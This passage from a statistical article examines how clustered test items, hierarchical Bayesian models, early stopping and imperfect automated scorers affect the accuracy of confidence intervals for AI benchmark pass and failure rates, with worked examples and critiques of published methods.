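| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 68% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 52% | 51% | 85% |

The "measured" column shows the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the items as independent. Their average width stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points in every row, even though the score's real standard deviation more than tripled. With ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, which implies 52% coverage. Qiu measured 51%. Two models could easily differ by ten points on such a test by chance.

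In the first two rows, measured coverage is higher than predicted, partly because the supply of templates is limited. The textbook formula assumes an infinite population of sources. When an evaluator draws t of T sources without replacement, the variance from differences between sources is multiplied by 1 − t/T, the *finite-population correction*. If the test uses 30 of 40 templates, only a quarter of that variance remains. The correction connects the two targets from the earlier example because it is close to 1 when the pool is vast and 0 when the test uses every source. A similar factor applies to the items within each source.

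The predictions are less accurate without the correction. Qiu found that the standard deviation was 3.52 times as large with ten templates as with 100, on questions that the pilot had not used. The textbook formula predicts a ratio of only 2.77 because it omits the correction, which lowers the standard deviation for 100 templates. With the correction, the predicted ratio is 3.49. These are medians over the 20 pilots, and the errors for single pilots ranged from −13% to +16%.

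The second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real programming tasks from 12 repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems, took ten at random as the pilot, and predicted the spread of scores on 40-task evaluations for the other 119. Repositories mattered much less than templates, accounting for a median of only 3.4% of the outcome variance. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

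For tests with two or more repositories, the corrected prediction was within 3% of the median measured ratio. Predictions based on three pilot systems were nearly as accurate as those based on ten. Without the correction, predictions were 25% to 35% too high. With a single repository, the corrected prediction was 1.24, compared with a measured ratio of 1.16.

The choice of repositories also shifted the centre. Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection, and the average score was three to four points below the rate for all 500 tasks. Knowing ρ does not correct this kind of error, but adjusting the scores for task difficulty removed most of it.

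### Widening the interval

To correct the intervals, Qiu then multiplied their width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), using ρ from the pilot. For ten templates with ten items each, this raises the ordinary standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

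The *cluster bootstrap* uses only the evaluation's own data. It repeatedly resamples whole sources with replacement and recalculates the score each time. On SWE-bench, its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. On GSM-Symbolic, its coverage was 85% with ten templates, compared with 90% for the ideal calculation. Because the difficulty mix was fixed, those ten templates included only three or four at each level.

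The repair did not work for *pass@16*, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts at an item succeeds. The widened intervals had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. Qiu suggests two explanations but could not fully separate them. The pilot may have been too small to estimate the variance of such a nonlinear score, or the textbook factor may omit parts of the sampling plan that matter more here. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage only to 88% and 82%, respectively. Safety evaluators often want the probability that at least one of many attempts produces harmful output, which is the same kind of quantity, so a correction tested on single attempts may not carry over.

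Pilot data can also leak into the test data. Qiu at first split the templates into pilot and test sets within each difficulty level, which put different versions of the same original question in both sets. Correcting this hardly changed the results for single attempts, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%.

The formula can predict the variation well even when shared sources don't cause it. As a control, Qiu grouped MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated test used all the problems from 12 of these groups, widening the intervals as if the groups were sources raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the variation arose because some tests contained more hard problems than others. With a fixed mix of subjects and levels, ordinary intervals already had 99% coverage. Any grouping that explains some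 of the variance will appear to confirm the formula, so an evaluator should fix the mix first and then calculate ρ for the sources that still vary.

The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of a single evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if several evaluations can use the same ρ. They may not be able to, because the GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model, and on SWE-bench ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the design effect would be 1.1 at the low end of that range and 2.4 at the high end. A value from earlier systems is good enough for choosing how many sources to include, but Qiu advises recalculating ρ from the new system's results once they are available. That is hard to do on a test with one or two sources, where the evaluator may have only the value from earlier systems.

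## Does a hierarchical model restore valid intervals?

A hierarchical model estimates both the average pass rate and the differences between sources from the same results, so it doesn't need a value of ρ from earlier systems. If it describes the sources correctly and there are enough of them, its credible interval for the population rate has about the stated coverage. But several published Bayesian analyses that model items or clusters separately give intervals only for the tested items, and readers can easily mistake these for intervals for the population rate.

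### From items to sources

A common version of the model generates results in three steps:

1. The population has an average pass rate θ, and a number d controls how similar the sources are.
2. Each source j gets its own pass rate θ_j, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, whose mean is θ.
3. Each item from source j passes with probability θ_j.

The source rates have variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so ρ = 1/(d + 1). With d = 9, for example, ρ is 0.1.

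Nobody observes θ_j, so the analyst averages the likelihood over all its possible values. The number of passes y among m items from one source then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution,

P(y) = C(m, y) · B(y + dθ, m − y + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where C(m, y) counts the ways to choose y items from m, and B is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all J sources, and then by a prior for θ and d, gives a posterior with only two unknowns.

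A source's observed pass rate differs from θ because the source is easier or harder than average, and because m items give only a rough estimate of its rate. The posterior variance of θ reflects both and is approximately

θ(1 − θ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / J,

which is the binomial variance times the design effect. In the earlier example of 20 templates with ten items each, the posterior's standard deviation therefore rises to 3.9 points, which matches the real variation of the score. More items per template shrink only the (1 − ρ)/m term, so beyond a certain point only more templates make the posterior narrower.

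The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to this model with sources as the independent observations. A benchmark with 5,000 items from five repositories therefore has only five observations, which is too few for a good normal approximation.

With few sources, the posterior is also wider because the variation between sources is hard to estimate. If the source averages are normal with equal variance, and the prior is flat in their mean and in the logarithm of their variance, the posterior for θ is exactly a Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The larger multiplier from that distribution follows from Bayes' rule, whereas clustered standard errors need it as a separate adjustment.

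### A simulation from the fitted model

In Bowyer and colleagues' experiment with grouped questions, only this beta-binomial model gave intervals with the right coverage. The researchers drew θ from a flat distribution and d from an exponential distribution with mean 1, generated results in the three steps above, and analysed them with the same model and priors.

The fitted model matched the one that generated the data, which guaranteed the right average coverage apart from computational errors, as with the flat prior for independent items. The experiment is therefore good evidence against Wald intervals, including clustered ones, on small grouped benchmarks, but weak evidence that a beta-binomial model fits real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors in each of their experiments, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones.

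Reusing the prior for d can make intervals too wide when ρ is small. The prior implies a median ρ of 0.59 and a probability of about 1 in 8,000 that ρ is below 0.1. That is reasonable for rewordings of a template, but Qiu's median for repositories in SWE-bench Verified was 0.034. The computation worsens the mismatch because it relies on 10,000 draws from the prior. The largest d among them would be about 10, so the posterior could hardly contain any ρ below 0.09. With 20 tasks per repository and a true ρ of 0.034, the interval would be roughly 30% too wide, even with hundreds of repositories.

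### Two averages from one posterior

A hierarchical model also improves the estimates for individual sources, through *partial pooling*. If θ and d are known, the posterior mean for a source with y passes in m items is (dθ + y)/(d + m). For example, if θ = 80% and d = 9, the estimate for a template with four passes in ten items is 59% instead of 40%.

The same posterior therefore gives intervals for both the average rate of the tested sources and the population average θ. In the example with 20 templates, the standard deviation is 2.7 points for the tested templates and 3.9 for the population. Software can easily mislabel the narrower interval as the one for the population average.

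This appears to have happened in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), which presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends evaluations early. For pass/fail results, optstop gives each item its own pass rate and assumes that the log-odds of these rates follow a normal distribution. Pilditch calls the target the population mean, but the program averages the pass rates of the tested items.

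Pilditch tested the model on simulated benchmarks of 20, 50 and 100 items with ten attempts each, drawing the item rates from a beta distribution with d = 10. For true rates between 10% and 90%, the nominal 94% intervals contained the population rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to finite samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population mean.

The difference between the two averages is enough to explain the low coverage. With d = 10 and ten attempts, differences between items and randomness between attempts contribute equally to the variance of the score. An interval for the tested items accounts only for the randomness between attempts, so it is too narrow for the population by a factor of √2, and its coverage falls from 94% to 82%. The reported 94% intervals average 7.0 points wide, which is consistent with this explanation, since the expected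 width is 7.1 points for the tested items and 10.0 for the population.

HiBayES, the same institute's framework for analysing finished evaluations, has a deeper hierarchy, with responses nested within items, items within tasks and tasks within broader domains. The quantity its intervals estimate depends on the level at which the analyst averages and on whether the average is over the tested units or the population. Pilditch says HiBayES gives better calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods but reports no coverage figures for it.

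### A separate prior for every item

Other Bayesian analyses give each item its own pass rate with an independent prior, and no common distribution connects the rates. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to rank models on mathematics competitions with about 30 problems. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to refusals and agent tasks, extending a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. Both papers draw inferences about a fixed list of items.

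For a fixed list of questions, separate pass rates allow more informative summaries than an average. Kher and colleagues tested a web-search agent on 27 questions from the GAIA benchmark. It answered 17 correctly in a single run, but after repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six. The second figure would matter more to an operator who needs dependable answers.

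Neither group tested the coverage of intervals for an average pass rate. Hariri and colleagues checked ranking probabilities in simulations with known pass rates. With 80 attempts per question, two simulated models with rates of 60.8% and 62.1% were ranked correctly 83.7% of the time, close to the 87% the formula predicted. For their pass/fail benchmarks, Kher and colleagues measured error against an estimate from all the data. They do report coverage for graded scores from a language-model judge, where nominal 90% intervals contained the true value in 98% to 100% of runs.

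Independent priors have an unexpected effect on averages. A uniform prior for each of 200 items looks noncommittal, but it implies a prior for their average that is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of only two points. For pass/fail results with N attempts per item, the formula used by Hariri and colleagues puts the centre of the posterior at

(1 + N × observed pass rate) / (N + 2).

Suppose a model passes each of 200 items 95% of the time, and the observed pass rate is also 95%.

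| Attempts per item | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 61.7% to 68.3% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 80.3% to 84.0% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 90.1% to 91.7% |
| 80 | 93.9% | 93.5% to 94.3% |

Every interval excludes the true rate. More items make the problem worse, because they narrow the interval without moving its centre.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of the same shift. In a test of whether models invent JavaScript packages, the small language model Mamba-2.8B ran 25 times on each prompt. The observed rate was 4%, but the version of the analysis with a uniform prior for every prompt gave 7%, with an interval from 6% to 9%. With 25 attempts, the formula turns 4% into 7.4%.

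Hariri and colleagues prove that the shift doesn't affect rankings, because the formula moves every model's score by the same rule. They also show that multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by (N + 2)/N gives the standard deviation for the ordinary average. An interval built around the observed average with this standard deviation avoids the shift. With 80 attempts in the example, it runs from 94.6% to 95.4%.

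### When parameters multiply

The classical theorem excludes models that add a parameter for every new item. In *Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, Vladimir Spokoiny worked out how fast the number of parameters can grow. His analysis covers finite samples and allows the model to be wrong. For p parameters and n independent, identically distributed observations, the posterior is close to normal if p³/n is small. Credible regions that use the posterior's own covariance matrix need p⁴/n to be small. The maximum likelihood estimate needs only a small p/n to approach the best-fitting value.

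With 200 items and five attempts at each, a model with one rate per item has p = 200 and n = 1,000, so p³/n is 8,000. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 80 million attempts. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they concern the joint posterior of all 200 rates. The posterior of the average can look normal with far fewer attempts, because it combines many independent rates. In the table above, it is close to normal with one attempt per item, but its centre is 30 points too low.

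The beta-binomial model avoids this growth by averaging over the source rates, so it has only two parameters however many sources there are. But the analyst must assume a shape for the distribution of source rates.

### Clusters inferred from the prompts

Most hierarchical analyses need labels that show which items share a source, but Llewellyn and colleagues infer the groups. They convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts with similar embeddings. The number of groups has a prior. All prompts in a group share one pass rate, each group's rate has an independent uniform prior, and the reported average weights all groups equally.

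They tested two small language models on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool. Their statistical model reduced the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73% compared with simpler methods, but the comparison did not measure interval coverage. They estimate that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Better predictions don't imply a valid interval for new kinds of attack. The model has no common distribution with an unknown mean for the group rates, so its interval is only for the average over the groups in the test. With enough attempts, the width of that interval falls almost to zero, even if the test contains only a few groups.

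Weighting groups equally also changes the quantity being estimated. For Mamba-2.8B on one set of attacks, the plain average was 31%, the average over inferred groups was 25% or 26% depending on the type of embedding, and the average over groups labelled by people was 20%. Llewellyn and colleagues treat these differences as corrections of a systematic error. That is right if the target is a rate that weights each kind of attack equally, but not if it is the rate on a population with the same mix of prompts as the test.

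The beta-binomial model also changes the weights, though less sharply. Suppose an AI model passes 60% of 50 tasks from one repository and 90% of 50 tasks that each come from a different repository. The plain score is 75%. With ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial estimate is about 86%, because the beta-binomial model treats the large repository as one draw from a population of repositories. If large repositories are generally harder, neither figure is the average over future tasks unless those tasks have the same mix of repository sizes.

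Some of the published intervals also look too narrow. On the set of attacks with a 31% average, the textbook interval runs from 22% to 40%, which implies at most about 100 prompts, or 2,500 attempts. A binomial posterior from 2,500 attempts would have a 95% interval at least 3.6 points wide, but the published interval for the single-group version is 31% to 31%.

### When the hierarchy is wrong

An analyst has little evidence about the shape of the distribution that sources come from, but the shape often matters little for the average pass rate. In Pilditch's simulation, the item rates came from a beta distribution, so the optstop model had the wrong shape. A model with the correct beta distribution had almost the same bias, width and coverage (81%, compared with 80% for optstop). But this was an easy test, because both shapes had a single peak for most of the simulated rates. On real coding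 problems, Zhou and colleagues found that models usually passed every attempt at a problem or failed every attempt.

Koers and colleagues explain why the posterior can stay correctly centred when the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, though their theorem does not cover pass/fail data. In their setting, each observation is a vector formed by transforming a hidden random function and adding normal noise with known covariance. The function is drawn separately for each observation, and the transformation depends on θ. A normal likelihood with the correct mean and covariance then keeps the posterior centred on the true θ, but the posterior's width may be wrong.

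The same pattern appears if an analyst fits a normal model to the average scores of many equally large sources. The estimate of θ is the plain average of these scores, and its variance is estimated from their observed spread, so the interval for θ is valid in large samples whatever the shape of the scores' distribution. But the interval for the variance between sources can have the wrong coverage if the scores aren't normally distributed. For example, if 5% of templates always fail and the rest always pass, a nominal 95% interval for the variance between templates covers the true value only about 50% of the time without a sandwich correction.

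The choice of summary can matter more than the choice of shape. In a model based on log-odds, converting the average log-odds to a probability gives the pass rate of a typical item, not the average pass rate. If the log-odds have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the typical item has a pass rate of 88%, but the average pass rate is 78%. Pilditch avoids confusing the two by averaging the items' pass rates.

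Omitting a level from the model reduces coverage more. Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates, with ten requests per template and five attempts per request. Templates account for 10% of the outcome variance, requests within a template for 60%, and attempts for 30%. An analysis that pools all 1,000 attempts has coverage of about 50% for the population rate. A hierarchical model that includes requests but ignores templates raises this to 82%. To reach 95%, the model must also include templates and allow for their small number.

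Hierarchical models are also less reliable when sources barely differ. A variance can't be negative, so zero is on the boundary of the permitted range, where the classical theorem does not apply. With 20 sources that are in fact identical, a flat prior on the variance between sources typically makes the interval for θ only about a fifth wider than necessary. Methods that plug in a single estimate of the variance can instead make the interval too narrow. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories and ρ = 0.034, the repositories' scores differ by no more than expected by chance in over half of evaluations. An analyst who then sets the variance to zero gets the binomial interval, although the true design effect is 1.65. A Bayesian model averages over the possible variances, but with two repositories the result depends mostly on the prior.

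The intervals also fail when the true pass rate is at or very near 0% or 100%. In the simulation by Pilditch, coverage was zero when the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%. For numerical stability, optstop restricts each item's pass rate to between about 0.25% and 99.75%, so no interval for the average can extend beyond those limits. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, optstop's interval for the failure rate always lies above the true rate.

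### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator can save money by checking the posterior during a test and stopping once it is precise enough. By default, optstop stops when a 97% interval is narrower than five percentage points. It can also stop when further attempts barely narrow the interval. Pilditch tested it in nine settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the average score by 0.6 percentage points.

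Pilditch then reshuffled the items 15 times in each of the six settings with pass/fail or continuous scores. In all 90 cases, the interval at the stopping point contained the score from the full run. Pilditch describes this as a check on precision. It doesn't test coverage, because the shortened run and the full run share the same data. The population rate can also remain uncertain when the interval is narrow. If a model passes half of 198 questions and half of the outcome variance lies between questions, a 97% interval for the population rate can't be narrower than about 11 points, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

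Bayesians often argue that the stopping rule is irrelevant. The posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the observed data, so it is the same whether the evaluator planned to stop at 300 items or stopped there because the interval was narrow. If the prior matches the process that generates the true rates, average coverage is also correct under any stopping rule. Coverage at one particular true rate can change, because the rule affects which data sets lead to a report. (In optstop, the argument applies only to the model for groups of items. The prior for a single item depends on that item's own results.)

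Stopping a test once the interval is narrow enough usually does little harm when that takes many items. At a pass rate of 80%, a 95% interval five points wide requires about 980 independent items. If the observed rate is one standard error too high, the test needs only about 5% fewer items, so it is almost the same as a test of fixed length.

When the rate is near 0% or 100%, intervals become narrow after few results. With a flat prior, 71 refusals in a row give an interval from 95.01% to 99.96%, which is narrow enough to stop the evaluation. If the true refusal rate is 95%, this happens in 2.6% of evaluations, and the interval falls just above the true rate. In a simulated test by Pilditch with a true success rate of 0.65%, the program stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%.

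To prevent this, optstop by default multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the threshold if the estimated success rate is below 1%. An estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger this safeguard, but when the limit was raised to 10% in the same simulation, the test continued to 910 attempts and the estimate fell to 0.8%. The safeguard applies only to low rates, so it does not protect a refusal test that counts refusals as passes, where a good model scores near 100%. The evaluator should instead count harmful responses as successes. The order of items also matters, because a test that begins with easy items may stop before it reaches the hard ones, and the evaluation software that runs optstop does not shuffle items by default.

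Kher and colleagues instead adapt the choice of which prompt to run next, picking the one that should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a given pass rate. Their algorithm needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on the agent benchmarks, but barely reduced the number on a set of harmful requests that the model nearly always refused. They argue that the posterior remains valid, which is true for each prompt's rate under the assumed prior. But the raw share of passes over all runs would be misleading because uncertain prompts get more runs, so the analyst has to estimate each prompt's rate first and then average the estimates.

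Stopping when the interval excludes a threshold is much more harmful than stopping when it is narrow enough. Suppose an evaluator adds requests in equal batches and stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes a required refusal rate. If the true rate equals the requirement, the interval excludes it 5% of the time with a single check. In the normal approximation, this rises to about 19% with ten checks and about 32% with 50, and exclusion is certain with unlimited checks. A developer who checks ten times and stops early only when the interval lies above the requirement would pass such a model about 10% of the time, instead of 2.5% with one check. An evaluator who fixes the number of checks in advance can correct for this by using a wider interval at each check. For ten checks, ±2.56 standard errors instead of ±1.96 keeps the overall chance of a false exclusion at 5%.

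## What happens when the scorer makes mistakes?

Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models can correct the width of an interval, but they assume every pass and failure was scored accurately. A scorer's mistakes shift the interval's centre, as in the earlier example where the scorer counted apologies as refusals.

### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a scorer flags every response that it classifies as a failure. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of real passes it leaves unflagged. If the real failure rate is f, then

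flagged rate = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f).

If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the flagged rate is 0.9 × 2% + 3% × 98% = 4.74%. The scorer classifies 96.9% of responses correctly, yet the apparent failure rate is more than double the true rate. Real passes outnumber real failures 49 to 1, so a 3% error rate on passes is enough to make 62% of all flags false alarms.

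If the items are independent, the binomial model describes the flags correctly. The posterior becomes normal around the pseudo-true value, 4.74%, and its width is right for that rate, but the scorer's mistakes make 4.74% the wrong centre for estimating the true rate.

With 100 items, the flagged share has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the error of 2.74 points is 1.3 standard deviations. By a rough normal calculation, a nominal 95% interval then contains the real failure rate about 75% of the time. With 1,000 items, the same error is 4.1 standard deviations and the coverage is about 2%. The exact coverage of the Beta interval with a flat prior is lower, at 48% for 100 items and 0.1% for 1,000, because that interval lies higher than the normal one when failures are rare.

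Correcting the width with the sandwich variance doesn't help, because that variance equals the posterior variance here. An evaluator could widen the interval further, but the factor needed grows with the number of items. To contain the real rate 95% of the time, the normal interval would have to be 2.9 times as wide with 1,000 items and 7.4 times as wide with 10,000.

The bias can also go the other way. False alarms and missed failures cancel when the failure rate equals

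(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

which is 23% for this scorer. Below 23% the flagged rate is too high, and above it the flagged rate is too low. The scorer therefore makes good models look worse than they are and bad models look better.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for the flagged rate is a straight line in f:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × f, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

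A model that never fails still gets flags at a rate of 1 − specificity, and each extra point of real failures adds J points of flags. J is called *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose flags have nothing to do with real failures. Solving for f gives

f = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the scorer in the example flags 47 of 1,000 responses, the corrected failure rate is (4.7% − 3%)/0.87 = 1.95%. If the error rates are known, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.5%. This interval is wider than the uncorrected one because the correction also divides the standard error by J. If the scorer flags 25 responses, the estimate is −0.6%. A Bayesian analysis avoids negative rates because the prior gives them no probability.

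Evaluators rarely know the error rates and have to estimate them from a *calibration set*, a group of responses that people have labelled and the scorer has also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction with an interval that allows for uncertainty in both data sets. (Most papers on language-model judges, including theirs, count a correct answer as the positive case. That swaps the two terms, so their sensitivity is the specificity of a scorer that flags failures. J is the same either way.) Write g for the flagged rate, and let the calibration set contain m_F real failures and m_P real passes. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

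[ g(1 − g)/n + f² × sens(1 − sens)/m_F + (1 − f)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_P ] / J².

When failures are rare, f² is tiny and (1 − f)² is close to 1, so nearly all of the calibration error comes from the specificity. An evaluator should therefore label mostly real passes. In the example, splitting 200 labels evenly gives a standard deviation of at least 1.9 points, while labelling 180 passes and 20 failures brings it down to 1.4. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot to choose the split.

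One simulation used a scorer with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 1,000 scored items and 200 labels, with 10,000 runs at each of 21 true pass rates. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few pass rates where the scorer's errors happened to cancel. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at all 21 pass rates.

The next test used real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, and 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates had coverage of 95% to 99%, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

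The scorer may not be worth using, since the evaluator could simply report the failure rate among the human-labelled items. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has lower variance than this simpler one. With unlimited scored items and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the scorer helps only for moderate pass rates. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

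### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the flagged rate without estimating the scorer's error rates separately. Code a real failure as 1 and a real pass as 0, and code flags in the same way. The real failure rate is then

average of real outcomes = average of flags + average of (real outcome − flag).

The evaluator uses the large scored set to estimate the average flag, and the human-labelled set to estimate the average of the human label minus the flag. If the labelled items are a random sample from the same population, the sum of these two estimates is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, however bad the scorer is.

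A bad scorer can still make the estimate noisy. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the flags a weight λ:

estimate = real failure share among labelled items + λ × (flagged share among scored items − flagged share among labelled items).

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and setting λ = 0 leaves the scorer out. With unlimited scored items, the best λ is the difference in real failure rates between flagged and unflagged items. In the example, 38% of flagged responses and 0.2% of unflagged ones are real failures, so λ should be about 0.38.

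The table shows approximate standard deviations of the estimated failure rate. It assumes 1,000 human labels from a random sample, unlimited scored items, and the same scorer as before.

| Method | Real failure rate 2% | Real failure rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 points | 1.26 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.63 points | 0.74 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.55 points | 0.66 points |
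| PPI++, best λ | 0.36 points | 0.64 points |

At a failure rate of 20%, every correction gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. When the failure rate is 2%, Rogan–Gladen and plain prediction-powered inference are less precise than the labels alone, even though the scorer is right on 97% of responses. PPI++ is still more precise, but using the scorer helps only as much as adding 490 labels would.

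The three corrections rank in this order generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a random calibration sample, Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than plain prediction-powered inference unless the scorer is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance possible for pass/fail outcomes.

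The simulations used 2,000 items, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, and scorers with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80%. Each combination had 1,000 runs. The corrected 90% intervals all contained the true value in about 90% of runs or more. But when sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three model pairs from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges were poor, with J usually between 0.14 and 0.46. Coverage of the uncorrected interval ranged from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on whether a judge's errors happened to cancel. PPI++ had about the right coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely narrowed down the win rate.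 But each calibration set had only 41 to 49 human-labelled items, and a textbook 90% interval from those labels alone would be at most 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no information.

Small calibration sets are especially risky when failures are rare. Arawjo's software requires 15 human labels, and he recommends at least 30 for each condition. In the example with 2% failures, a random sample of 30 labels contains no real failure 55% of the time, and the scorer agrees with all 30 human labels 38% of the time. When they all agree, plain prediction-powered inference makes no correction and returns the original interval around 4.74%. Arawjo acknowledges the general problem of perfect agreement and suggests adding two artificial disagreements to the labelled data, one in each direction.

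### Three unknowns in one posterior

A Bayesian analysis can treat the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns. Suppose the scorer flags k of n unlabelled items. In the calibration set, it flags a real failures and misses b, and it flags c real passes and leaves d unflagged. The likelihood is

g^k (1 − g)^(n−k) × sens^a (1 − sens)^b × (1 − spec)^c spec^d × f^(a+b) (1 − f)^(c+d),

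where g is the flagged rate implied by the three unknowns. The factor f^(a+b) (1 − f)^(c+d) belongs there only if the labelled items are a random sample from the population of interest. An evaluator who deliberately labelled many failures must leave it out, because the share of failures in the calibration set then reflects that choice.

Chen and colleagues derive the Fisher information for the full likelihood and show that the maximum likelihood estimate is asymptotically normal as both samples grow in a fixed proportion. If the prior is continuous and positive, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this result to the posterior. The posterior for f is then centred correctly, and in large samples it is as narrow as PPI++ with the best λ. These results require the true values of all three unknowns to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

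J must also stay away from zero. If J is zero, the flagged rate is the same whatever the failure rate, so the flags contain no information about f. Without the final factor of the likelihood, f then cannot be identified, because the labels provide information only about the scorer's error rates. The joint analysis without that factor has the same large-sample variance as Rogan–Gladen. With a random calibration sample, the human labels can still identify f on their own, although Chen and colleagues exclude J = 0 there too.

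Both samples have to grow because the evaluator can't learn from scored items alone how often the scorer is wrong. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of the failure rate in the 2% example when the calibration set stays fixed and is used only to estimate the error rates.

| Scored items | Error rates known exactly | 1,000 passes, 100 failures labelled | 100 passes, 100 failures labelled |
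|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 points | 0.99 points | 2.07 points |
| 10,000 | 0.24 points | 0.66 points | 1.94 points |
| 100,000 | 0.08 points | 0.62 points | 1.92 points |

With 100 labelled passes, going from 1,000 to 100,000 scored items barely narrows the credible interval. The posterior doesn't become normal either, because its shape depends on the calibration counts. If the scorer raised three false alarms on 100 passes and missed ten of 100 failures, flat priors and unlimited scored items give a 95% interval for the failure rate from about 0.1% to 4.2%. Even a scorer with no false alarms on 100 passes could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 2.9%, by the flat-prior bound for zero failures, which is more than the failure rate the evaluator wants to measure.

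Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A Stanford team tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for signs of infection, and 1.5% of the sample tested positive. According to *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), the team's data gave a 95% interval for the infection rate of 0.7% to 1.8%, and a Bayesian reanalysis gave 0.3% to 2.4%. Most of the extra width came from allowing the test's sensitivity and specificity to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) use a hierarchical model for that variation in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. An evaluator could do the same for a judge whose error rates differ between tested models, but would need calibration data from several models.

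### No human labels

Without any human labels, the evaluator learns the flagged rate and nothing else. A flagged rate of 4.74% could come from any of these combinations:

| Failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 95.26% |
| 2% | 90% | 97% |
| 4.74% | 100% | 100% |
| 9.48% | 50% | 100% |

The failure rate is therefore not identified, which violates one of the conditions of the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The posterior still exists because the prior provides the information about the failure rate that the data lack.

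Suppose an analyst knows that the sensitivity is 90%, believes that the specificity is between 95% and 100%, and uses flat priors for the specificity and the failure rate. As the number of items grows, the posterior for the failure rate approaches a nearly flat distribution from 0% to 5.3%. If the analyst instead assumes a specificity of at least 97%, the posterior is nearly flat from 2.0% to 5.3%. With the same data, the second analysis rules out a failure rate of 1% and the first doesn't. Neither posterior becomes Gaussian or stops depending on the prior, however many items the scorer marks.

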